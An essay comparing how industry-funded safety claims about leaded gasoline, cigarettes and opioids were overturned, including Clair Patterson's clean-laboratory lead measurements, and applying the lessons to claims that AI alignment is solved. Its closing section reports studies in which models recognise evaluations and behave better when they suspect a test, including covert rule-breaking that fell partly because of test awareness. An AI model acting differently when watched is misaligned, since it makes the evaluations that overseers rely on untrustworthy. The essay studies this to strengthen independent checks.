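# What Overturned Industry Safety Claims about Lead, Tobacco and Opioids, and Which Checks Exist for AI Alignment

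## How industry reassured the public about lead, cigarettes and opioids

The makers of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids told the American public for decades that their products were safe, or that nobody had proved them harmful. All three products injured very large numbers of people. The makers also paid for much of the research and many of the experts behind these assurances. An industry-built safety consensus is a widespread belief that a product is safe, or not proven harmful, sustained mainly by research, experts and publicity that its makers pay for.

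The history bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because a developer may one day announce that its most capable systems reliably do what people intend, and most of the evidence for that would probably come from the developer. What overturned the older assurances is a rough guide to the outside checks that might catch a false announcement about AI.

### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, a combustion fault that limits power. *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik 2005), reports that sales began in February 1923 without any safety research. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it. In October 1924 workers making the additive at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane, and five died within a week.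 New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The makers suspended distribution in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for later that month.

Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate hazards in the plants, made the argument that settled the conference. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline immediately if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but said that a product of such value should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion" (reprinted in Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). Alan Loeb, who later studied the episode, used the name "Kehoe rule" for the principle that critics must demonstrate a risk before anyone limits the product's use.

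The rule let sales continue while the question of harm was open, though it sounds like ordinary respect for evidence. Slow poisoning by small doses takes years to show, and any study that finds harm will have gaps, each of which is a reason to go on selling under the rule. Loeb pointed out that the Ethyl Corporation did well either way, because it would be proved right if the lead was harmless, and the public would carry the risk until somebody could prove otherwise. Nobody could have enforced the promise to stop, either.

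Kehoe had in effect put the burden of proof on critics of leaded gasoline. A hospital director from New York proposed the opposite, keeping leaded gasoline off the market until somebody showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. In 1925 neither side could have proved its case conclusively, so whichever side bore the burden of proof would lose. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from a study they had sponsored at the federal Bureau of Mines. Kovarik reports that the contract for that study gave General Motors control over the results and when they were released. Scientists including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept its animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not build up.

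A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations governed its sale. The members warned that wider use might create conditions unlike those they had studied, that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease, and that the investigation must continue. The public nevertheless concluded that the gasoline was safe, which the committee had not said. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the industry, at the industry's expense.

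That decision gave Kehoe a near-monopoly on research into lead in the body. Nriagu recounts that the lead industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe described the laboratory as "the only source of new information on this subject". Its work produced a reassuring account in which lead was a natural part of the environment, people excreted about as much as they took in, and infants did not fall ill below 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. Hardly anyone had independent data to dispute this until the geochemist Clair Patterson published his own estimates in 1965. By the early 1970s, American refiners were adding more than 270,000 tons of lead to gasoline every year.

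### Cigarettes

The tobacco companies started from a weaker position, because damaging evidence was already in print. In 1950 a British and an American research team each found that lung cancer was many times more common among smokers, and by late 1953 newspapers were reporting experiments on mice. On January 4, 1954 the companies replied with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at some 43 million Americans. The advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), carried the names of most of the large cigarette makers and several growers' associations, and announced the committee's formation.

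The signatories made one flat assurance: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They otherwise cast doubt on the evidence, writing that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was to blame, and that the statistics against smoking might apply equally to other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of national repute and advised by a board with no interest in the industry. A worried smoker could conclude that the question was still open, that serious people were working on it, and that it was reasonable to keep smoking in the meantime.

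The tobacco industry's research committee did little research on smoking and health. Clarence Cook Little, its scientific head, testified in 1960 that it had carried out no studies of tobacco smoke. On January 11, 1964, the Surgeon General's advisory committee published its conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer, in a report that CSTS's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* ranks among the foremost scientific documents of the century. The industry's committee continued for more than thirty years after that report under a new name, the Council for Tobacco Research. When researchers surveyed the scientists it funded in 1989, only one in six said their project had anything to do with smoking and health. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events, a legal settlement dissolved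 the council and two sister bodies in 1998, and a court in 2006 forbade American tobacco companies to rebuild them in another form.

### Opioids

American doctors had often hesitated to prescribe opioids, painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone, for fear of addicting their patients. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. In the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one opioid, they had found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

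The count covered only people who took the drugs in hospital, under supervision, and Jick later confirmed that nobody had followed them after they went home. Nothing suggests that the count was wrong, but it has almost no bearing on a patient who takes pills every day for a bad back. In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues published a study in the same journal of how later authors had used the letter. They found 608 citations. In 72.2% of them the author cited the letter as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 80.8% the author left out that the patients had been in hospital. One author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Jick told NPR Illinois (2017) that he regretted how others had used his letter.

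It is harder to say how much damage the letter did. Juurlink and his co-authors believe that the way it was cited contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' worries. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think the letter by itself is unlikely to have had a profound effect, and treat it as a symbol of how drug companies and others exerted influence. A citation count cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not measure what doctors did.

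The Porter and Jick letter was one of fifteen scientific articles that Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched for in an archive of company documents released through litigation. Their paper, *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, reports that 3,666 documents mentioned at least one. Companies and others had used the articles to support five inaccurate claims: that opioids work for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, that they are rarely addictive, that no dose is too high, that screening tools can identify patients who will become addicted, and that many patients who seem addicted have "pseudoaddiction", meaning pain that needs more opioids. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template letter that cited Porter and Jick to answer doctors' fears. The template misdescribed how long Porter and Jick's patients had taken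 the drugs.

People with nothing to sell then repeated the claims. In 2014, a network of clinicians who treat homeless patients advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a drug disorder, based on a case report about one patient. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) counted 224 medical articles that had discussed the idea by 2014 and none that had tested it empirically. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, according to The Conversation.

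### Accepted belief and staged controversy

Lead and opioids differ from tobacco in that many experts believed the industry's claims. Yandell Henderson of Yale and other public health scientists opposed leaded gasoline in 1925, but over the following decades Kehoe became president of professional societies, and his account of lead was the mainstream one. The opioid claims got into textbooks, guidelines and training courses, and many doctors who repeated low addiction figures believed them. *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy*, an article on the risks of opioid misuse, cites one such figure from a review of 26 studies, which found signs of addiction in only 0.27% of participants, though the reviewers rated the evidence weak and only one of the studies had a control group.

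Cigarette makers never won that kind of agreement. Instead, they mostly made it look as if scientists were still arguing. The contrast is less clear in the early 1950s, when many doctors did resist the link between smoking and cancer, partly because most of them smoked. That honest doubt had largely gone by the time of the 1964 report, yet company spokesmen continued to call the link unproven into the late 1990s.

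The distinction affects which remedy can work. If experts sincerely hold a false belief, someone has to produce better evidence and get them to accept it. If experts have already dropped the belief and companies are pretending there is still a dispute, more evidence of the same kind will add little, but finding out who is paying for the dispute will help. A false claim about AI could take either form. The lead pattern would probably be harder to detect, since there would be few dissenting specialists to ask.

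### Four meanings of "breaking"

When people say a reassurance "broke", they may mean that experts changed their minds, official bodies changed their position, the companies conceded, or people stopped making, selling, prescribing or using the product as they had before. These events can happen years or decades apart.

| Event | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
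| Experts change their minds | From 1965, after Patterson's challenge | During the 1950s, after the studies of 1950 | Mostly in the 2010s; in 2017 the *New England Journal* attached a warning to the 1980 letter |
| Official bodies change position | 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency limits lead in gasoline; 1976, a federal court upholds it | January 11, 1964, the Surgeon General's committee reports | 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain |
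| Companies concede | No clear date; lead advocates still called the fuel safe in 1975 | October 1999, in part: Philip Morris acknowledges a medical consensus, then denies in February 2000 that this was an admission | May 2007, a company affiliated with Purdue pleads guilty to misbranding OxyContin |
| Conduct changes | 1970s, carmakers switch to unleaded fuel; by 1986 leaded gasoline is off the US market, according to Kovarik | Smoking declines slowly after 1964; the companies' research bodies close in 1998 | Prescribing falls after 2012, a year with 259 million opioid prescriptions |

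The dates in the row for experts are the least precise, because opinion shifted over years and no vote marks the change. But the order of events clearly differs by product. Cigarette makers made only a partial concession, 35 years after the government reached its conclusion. For opioids, the guilty plea came nine years before the CDC's advice, and prescribing kept rising for about five years after the plea. Lead was removed from American gasoline without any industry concession that can be dated.

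No single cause explains the whole timeline of how the industry safety claims were overturned. The internal tobacco documents whose release courts forced in the 1990s may help explain why the research bodies closed, but they came decades too late to have persuaded the Surgeon General's committee. Population studies persuaded that committee, but the companies still held out. The deaths at Bayway led to bans on leaded gasoline within weeks, yet it was back on sale in June 1926 and took another half century to disappear. Public belief changed on a different schedule, with the share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer rising from 41% in January 1954 to 92% in September 1999.

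### The claim that alignment is solved

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. A solved-alignment claim is a public claim that a developer, or the field as a whole, can now build highly capable AI systems that are reliably aligned. It goes well beyond a report that a particular model behaved well in tests, because it is about a method and therefore about systems that do not exist yet.

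A company might make the claim when it launches a product, or an industry association might make it while lobbying against a licensing law. Academic researchers with a promising training technique could also make it in good faith. The commercial gain would be large, because hospitals, banks and armies would pay more for a system they could leave unsupervised, and regulators would have less reason to insist on outside inspection.

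For now, AI companies mostly warn the public about their products rather than reassure it, which is the obvious objection to comparing them with tobacco companies. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, while AI executives talk up catastrophes that have not happened. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a warning about extinction in May 2023. Kayser-Bril suspects that such warnings are meant to draw lawmakers away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. His evidence is mainly the timing, which would look the same if the executives meant what they said.

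Sincere or not, the warnings give limited protection against later false reassurance. Kayser-Bril notes that talk of future danger let the companies argue that only they could control what they had built. That argument is a step toward claiming safety. Companies could also have less incentive to warn once customers compare brands on safety. Tobacco companies were using smokers' fears to sell cigarettes well before 1954. Philip Morris told smokers in 1943 that they were "safer smoking Philip Morris", and filters later sold on the same appeal. Kehoe freely admitted in 1925 that the additive was dangerous inside the factories. He said that discipline and careful warnings would control that hazard, and he kept it separate from the question of what exhaust fumes would do to everyone else.

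Some people also already apply the Kehoe rule to AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Some of those who ask for more evidence are independent academics who reasonably worry about acting on speculation. Casper and colleagues answer that requiring a high standard of proof too early blocks the rules that would bring in the evidence.

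Somewhat dated figures suggest that AI companies pay for and staff much of the research on which a claim to have solved alignment would rest. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's main conferences. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point taken money from, or worked for, a big technology company. They add that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit firms that the article did not list. Readers would want to know of such ties, even though they do not make an argument wrong.

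Industry funding can bias a body of research even if no one cheats. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. With the funding, they publish more, rise faster and train more students. In the paper's most concrete example, Meta researchers looking for benefits to users' well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than one time in ten if there were no effect. A project on the 2020 election used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of comparisons. It found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, and the researchers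 reported no significant effect. Both p-values would have met the standard used for benefits. The stricter standard is better practice, but Meta's researchers did not also apply it when they looked for benefits.

No single AI laboratory dominates research in its field as Kehoe dominated research on lead. Several developers compete, outside researchers publish a great deal, and a company can gain by exposing a rival's failures. That last safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the cigarette makers were also fierce rivals but still signed the 1954 statement together. AI developers also hold much of the data and own the most capable models, so outsiders often need their permission to study either.

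The histories of lead, tobacco and opioids were chosen because the industries' assurances proved false, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a claim to have solved alignment would be false. When a company paid for research, told the public that its product was safe and was right, there was no scandal and few historians took an interest, so nobody knows how many such cases there are. Industry funding may be about as common behind true assurances as behind false ones, in which case it is little help in telling them apart. The three cases can still show how a false assurance survives and what it took to end one.

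## How clean-laboratory measurement overturned the "normal" level of lead

Robert Kehoe based his defence of leaded gasoline on finding lead in everyone he tested, including people who had never handled the additive. He concluded that humans had always carried lead. If so, exhaust fumes added only a little to a natural level, and it seemed reasonable to make critics show actual harm first. His conclusion was wrong because he made mistakes in whom he tested and how.

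### Why lead looked natural

Kehoe began at the General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, where men making tetraethyl lead had died. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, recounts that Kehoe measured lead in the men who handled the compound and in men at the same plant who did not. The comparison group had lead in their blood too, and Kehoe took this to mean that lead was a "normal" constituent of the body. But these men also worked in a lead plant, so he had treated a less exposed group as if it were unexposed.

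When critics objected, Kehoe went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He tested the soil, food, water and tableware, and the villagers' blood, urine and feces, and again he found lead. The villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes himself, but he dismissed it and reported that the villagers proved his point.

His laboratory added a third error, because lead in its reagents, instruments and air contaminated every sample. If a laboratory adds 20 units of lead to each sample, a worker's sample containing 80 units will read 100, and another person's containing 1 unit will read 21. The worker's sample contains 80 times as much lead but appears to contain less than five times as much. Such contamination distorts the cleanest samples most, and Kehoe's argument depended on those samples.

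Kehoe's claim that people excrete about as much lead as they take in rested on careful experiments in which volunteers saved an exact duplicate of everything they ate and drank, along with all their urine and feces. He described this balance to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966 and, according to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), added that there was no way in which man "has ever been able to escape the absorption of lead". The balance was probably real, but it has no bearing on whether the level is natural, because a body can be in balance with either a clean or a contaminated diet.

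Doctors called lead levels near the average "normal", which made it easy to assume that those levels were natural and therefore harmless. Clair Patterson, the geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who challenged Kehoe in 1965, insisted on distinguishing the typical level, which is the amount of lead commonly found today, from the natural level, which is the amount present before people began polluting. Kehoe had measured only the typical level. Finding the natural level required testing samples that industrial lead had hardly reached, in a laboratory that did not add lead of its own.

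### Why a geochemist could measure it

Patterson came to the problem while trying to determine the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so an analyst can date a rock from its lead if they can measure tiny quantities and tell one kind of lead atom from another. Patterson had worked with mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by mass, at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1948, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, he started measuring lead while his fellow student Tilton measured the uranium. In *Clair Cameron Patterson*, Tilton (1998) remembers the laboratory where Patterson measured lead as very dusty.

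To measure how much lead came from dust and other sources in the laboratory, Patterson ran blanks, going through the whole procedure without a sample. He got his blank down to about 0.1 microgram, or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram). That was very good for the time, but it was still more than 300 times the lead he later found in a gram of fresh tuna. He then moved to Caltech and built cleaner rooms, which finally let him analyze the lead in an iron meteorite well enough to date the Earth in 1953. His figure, later refined to 4.55 billion years, is still accepted.

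Toxicologists had less reason to guard so carefully against contamination. They were mostly looking for amounts of lead large enough to make a factory worker ill, which an ordinary laboratory could detect. They also had no outside check on their results. Patterson and Settle (1976), in *The Reduction of Orders of Magnitude Errors in Lead Analyses*, point out that a geochemist who misjudged his blank (the lead introduced during analysis) soon found out, because the ages he calculated for his rocks would conflict with nuclear physics or well-established dates. Nobody knew in advance how much lead human blood should contain, so toxicologists could not recognize a wrong result in this way.

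### Keeping lead out

Patterson and Dorothy Settle, his colleague at Caltech, treated everything that came near a sample as contaminated. Half a litre of air in an ordinary laboratory may hold a nanogram of lead. In the laboratory they describe, fans push outside air through four filters, including one of charcoal to catch vapour from gasoline additives. The rooms stay at a higher pressure than the corridor so that air leaks outward. Staff change their shoes, cover their hair and wear plastic gloves for nearly everything, and once a week they flood the floors with distilled water.

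Purchased chemicals were also contaminated with lead. Reagent-grade chloroform, a solvent, contained about 50 nanograms of lead per millilitre, and washing it with acid and distilling it three times reduced that to 0.002. Analysts filled new plastic bottles with hot concentrated nitric acid for three days, then with warm dilute acid for about six more, before using them for water samples.

Even a perfect laboratory cannot correct for lead that contaminates a sample during collection. One team sampled about 170 lakes in the High Sierra of California by lowering a bucket from a helicopter, and found an average of 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram of water. Caltech researchers collected stream water from the same region by hand, wearing gloves and pointing the mouth of the bottle upstream, and found 0.015 nanograms per gram. Patterson and Settle estimate that the helicopter, which burned leaded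 fuel, emitted about three grams of lead while hovering over each lake, and that enough of it could have entered the bucket to explain the whole difference.

### Isotope dilution

To measure what was left, Patterson used isotope dilution. Lead has several isotopes, which differ in mass but react almost identically. The analyst adds a known quantity of lead, called the "spike", that is almost entirely one isotope, such as lead-206. Once the spike has mixed with the sample's own lead, a mass spectrometer measures the ratio of lead-206 to lead-208. The less lead the sample originally held, the more the spike shifts that ratio.

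Let *r* be the ratio of lead-206 to lead-208 in the sample before spiking, *R* the ratio after spiking, and *s* the number of lead-206 atoms in the spike. Then:

lead-208 atoms in the sample = *s* ÷ (*R* − *r*)

In ordinary lead, *r*, the ratio of lead-206 to lead-208, is about 0.5. Suppose the analyst adds 10 units of lead-206 and the ratio rises to 2.5. The sample must have held 10 ÷ (2.5 − 0.5), or 5, units of lead-208. Since lead-208 makes up about 52% of ordinary lead, the sample held roughly 9.6 units of lead altogether.

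The great advantage of isotope dilution is that losing some of the solution after mixing hardly matters. If half of it sticks to the glass, the glass removes the same share of both isotopes and their ratio doesn't change. But the method cannot distinguish the sample's own lead from lead that fell in from the air, so its accuracy depends on how well the analyst knows the blank, the amount of lead added by contamination.

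Patterson and Settle give an example of how easily a blank can mislead someone whose instrument measures only total lead. A piece of tuna contains 1 nanogram of lead. Acids, containers, air and a purifying column add 0.8 nanograms, two extractions add 0.3 each, and a last step adds 0.01, for a total of 1.41. Meanwhile, about 10% of the material is lost at each of three transfers, so the instrument reads a little over 1.8 nanograms. An analyst who subtracts the full 1.41 will report less than half a nanogram, because the transfers removed part of the contamination along with part of the sample. To get the right answer, the analyst has to work backward through each loss in turn. In this example, the contamination exceeded the lead in the sample even in a very clean laboratory, so the result depended heavily on measuring the contamination well.

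Other laboratories still had the problem in the 1970s. Murphy, a chemist at the National Bureau of Standards writing in the same conference volume as Patterson and Settle, describes a trial in which seven laboratories measured the lead in a prepared solution and then in pig's blood. They did fairly well on the solution. The blood held about a fifth as much lead and needed chemical treatment first, and their results for it were between 30% and 450% too high. Murphy says this was probably due to poor control of the blank.

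### Lead in tuna

The clearest demonstration came from albacore, a kind of tuna. A federal fisheries laboratory measured lead in fresh and canned albacore, and Caltech then measured it too. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reports the comparison. Tilton gives the figures, here in nanograms of lead per gram of muscle.

| Who prepared and analyzed the fish | Fresh | Canned | Canned ÷ fresh |
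|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries laboratory | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |
| Caltech | 0.3 | 1,400 | about 4,700 |
| Caltech prepared it, fisheries laboratory analyzed it | 20 | not given | not given |

Judging by the fisheries figures alone, tuna naturally contained a lot of lead. Canning appeared to add 300 nanograms to the 400 already in the fish, which meant that more than half the lead in canned tuna came from the sea. Removing lead from the canneries would have seemed to reduce a tuna eater's exposure by less than half, so it would not have seemed urgent.

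By Caltech's measurements, all but 0.3 of the 1,400 nanograms of lead entered the fish after it was caught. The apparent natural background was almost entirely contamination that a cannery could in principle keep out.

The two laboratories' results differed by a factor of only two on canned tuna, but by more than 1,300 on fresh tuna. A laboratory that checked its methods on ordinary, contaminated food would therefore have noticed nothing wrong. When Caltech staff cut up the fish, the fisheries laboratory's result fell from 400 to 20, which suggests that most of the false lead got in during preparation. But 20 was still about 67 times Caltech's own figure, so the analysis was adding lead too. The split between preparation and analysis is approximate, because it is based on a single sample that may not have come from the same fish. Barium, which the researchers measured as a control, varied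 by only a factor of two among the samples, so the fish themselves probably did not differ much.

Tuna skin carries thousands of nanograms of lead per gram, so one touch of a used blade could contaminate the muscle underneath. At Caltech, three people in gloves worked on a half-frozen fish, changed scalpels after the first cut, and shaved all six sides off the block of muscle before taking the piece they would analyze.

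The ratio for canned fish is only approximate, because lead levels vary from can to can. Patterson and Settle had earlier found between 100 and 900 nanograms of lead per gram in tuna from grocery stores. Even the lowest of those values is more than 300 times the fresh value. Lead also came from sources other than the solder in the cans. The National Bureau of Standards had some of the same catch commercially dried, ground and packed in plastic bags as a reference material. It contained the equivalent of 120 nanograms of lead per gram of fresh fish, which Patterson and Settle blamed on the processing machinery. Of the eleven university laboratories that received this material, most reported no lead value, and a few reported values that were much too high.

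In 1979 Patterson wrote to a federal food regulator that the agency's headquarters laboratory could not correctly analyze tuna for lead. When asked which other laboratories agreed with him, he replied that scientific matters are not decided by majority vote. The answer was arrogant, but if most laboratories share the same contamination, their agreement doesn't show that their results are correct. The agency eventually improved its methods, and by early 1982 Patterson thought its work met his standards. By 1993 lead solder was gone from American food containers.

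### Oceans, snow and bones

Patterson first came to suspect industrial lead while studying the ocean. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing about eighty times as much lead into the environment each year as was settling into ocean sediments. They called the figure provisional because much of the data was poor. A year later he and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto reported that surface water held 3 to 10 times as much lead as deep ocean water. Most elements, such as barium, show the opposite pattern, so the extra lead at the surface suggests that it arrived recently, from above.

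Later work suggested the contrast was even greater. By 1976 Patterson and Settle believed that the published values for deep water, about 30 nanograms per kilogram, were more than ten times too high, because the sampling device had picked up lead as it passed through the dirty water around the ship. They were designing a new sampler that would stay sealed in a bath of pure water until it reached the right depth.

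Isotopes could identify the source of the lead, which the earlier measurements had not done. Ores differ in their proportions of lead isotopes, so the proportions in a sample roughly indicate where its lead came from. In the winter of 1962–63, Patterson and Tatsumoto collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, in northern California. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* reports that lead in the snow matched lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south, and in gasoline from San Diego, but not lead in prehistoric sediments off the California coast.

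Polar snow falls in layers that stay in order, so researchers could date the lead in it. By 1970 Patterson and his colleagues had found over 100 times as much lead in modern Greenland snow as in snow from before the industrial revolution, with most of the increase in the previous century. They also found an increase in Antarctica, about a tenth as large. Later measurements with better blanks reduced the Antarctic figure to a factor of two. Patterson's laboratory had not been clean enough for the purest snow on Earth, and he co-authored some of the later work on Antarctic ice. The Greenland result held up, and by 1991 the lead in Greenland snow had fallen by a factor of 7.5 in about twenty years, as countries took lead out of gasoline.

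The natural level of lead in humans took longest to establish. In 1965 Patterson had no uncontaminated people to measure, so he estimated their lead from how chemically related metals, such as calcium and barium, are distributed between rocks and the body. *Lead*, an article in Caltech's magazine that October, gives his conclusion that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The average American's blood held 0.25 parts per million, and doctors recognized lead poisoning at 0.5 to 0.8. That average looked reasonably safe when compared with the poisoning threshold, as Kehoe preferred, but starting from Patterson's natural level, people were most of the way to being poisoned.

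The 1965 estimate was arguably a guess, and Patterson acknowledged in the same article that direct measurements would have to wait for such things as old bones. In 1979 he and two colleagues published results from Peruvian skeletons about 1,600 years old. Modern people had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead in their bones, with no comparable change in barium. A year later, Settle and Patterson put the increase at 500-fold. The range is wide, but every figure is well above the 1965 estimate and far above the prevailing view that industry had at most doubled the natural amount.

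### The reaction to Patterson

Kehoe, one of the reviewers of the 1965 paper, recommended publication because he thought the journal should "let the man, with his obvious faults, speak" and so display them. He called Patterson woefully ignorant of biology. Kehoe agreed that people had spread minerals over the Earth, but said the human body seemed flexible enough to cope with the lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for such an adaptation to evolve.

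Another toxicologist called the paper "rabble rousing" and noted that fifteen nations at a World Health Organization conference had just agreed that lead in blood and urine had not changed significantly in two decades. That could have been true, but those decades came well after the introduction of leaded gasoline, and a level that stayed flat for twenty years could still be a hundred times the natural one.

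The two men took their argument to Washington in June 1966, when Senator Edmund Muskie held hearings on air pollution. Kehoe testified on June 9 and, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, said he had more experience in the field than "anybody else alive". Muskie asked him several times whether a harmless substitute for lead, if one existed, would be better for health. Kehoe would not accept the premise, saying that every new material had to be investigated first because it might have unknown effects. He had never asked for such an investigation of lead before it went on sale. He eventually conceded that he would gladly trade any risk for certain safety.

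On June 15, Patterson told the senators that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead a year and industry released millions. When Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural from typical levels, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." Kehoe had said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since the 1930s, and Patterson replied that figures from the National Air Sampling Network showed the opposite trend. Needleman adds that the early Cincinnati samples came more often from industrial sites, which alone could have produced the apparent decline.

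By then Patterson was losing funding. The American Petroleum Institute had paid for his ocean research, and University of Chicago Magazine's *Immeasurable* reports that oil industry leaders threatened to withdraw support after he published the results in 1963. In a 1992 letter, Patterson told Needleman that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation had tried to "buy me out" with research funds, that his contracts with the petroleum institute and the Public Health Service then lapsed, and that some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. This is his own account, and Needleman and Tilton both admired him. The lapsed contracts do not prove retaliation, but they do show the value of having other funders, because the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation kept his work going.

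The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, left Patterson off the panel that wrote its 1971 report on airborne lead. According to Needleman, no member of the panel had ever worked on the subject. Kehoe was a consultant to the panel. An employee of DuPont, which made the additive, drafted the sections on lead compounds in gasoline and on the health of adults. The panel largely ignored Patterson's results. It found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood, and the industry announced that the nation's leading scientific body had cleared its product.

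In 1978 the council appointed Patterson to a new panel of twelve, whose report came out in 1980. This time the majority accepted his main point, writing that typical concentrations of lead in the air were 10 to 100 times the natural background for average populations, and 1,000 to 10,000 times for people in cities. They still asked for more research, including on whether lead affects intelligence, and said that the margin between typical and toxic levels in adults needed to be better defined. Patterson wrote a 78-page dissent. He wanted industry to begin removing lead at once from gasoline, food containers, paint and glazes, and called it "intrinsically wrong" to mine millions of tons of a poison and spread it where people live.

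The panel agreed about the natural level of lead but disagreed about what followed from it. Clean measurement had discredited Kehoe's baseline and the argument that lead was harmless because it had always been there. It also cast doubt on earlier research into lead's effects, since Settle and Patterson pointed out that the supposedly lead-free controls in laboratory and field studies contained far more than natural amounts. But a thousandfold increase in the lead in bones does not show that anybody is ill. Patterson argued that so large an excess very probably disturbed the workings of cells, and even Needleman thought this only a "semi-scientific" statement. To establish harm, someone had to compare people with more and less lead in their bodies and find that those with more did worse.

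The measurements also did not change policy on their own. One expert panel largely ignored Patterson in 1971, the federal limits came in 1973, and another panel accepted his baseline in 1980.

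## How an AI system's alignment could be measured independently

Clair Patterson's lead figures eventually convinced other experts because he had a clean instrument, blank samples to detect contamination, rocks of known age to test his methods on, other laboratories to compare results with, and some funders with no stake in the answer. Anyone who wanted to independently test a developer's claim to have solved alignment would need an equivalent of each.

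### Tests that a model can recognize

Researchers usually measure alignment with behavioural tests, in which they put a model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. The main threat to the validity of these tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Invented scenarios tend to contain clues that they are tests, such as a bland company name or an incriminating email that is too easy to find.

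Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one test and one real case at random, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Developers have since replaced all of those models with more capable ones.

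*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models behave differently when they recognize a test, which can make the results misleading. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. Some of the improvement was therefore a reaction to the test, though how much is unknown.

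Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of its real rate. A model that misbehaves in 0.5% of all situations and never recognizes a test will get the same result. Lead from the air and reagents in Kehoe's laboratory similarly hid differences between people's lead levels.

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In early 2026, Apollo Research examined a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misalignment. But the model talked about being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much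 more experimental work, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, still listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

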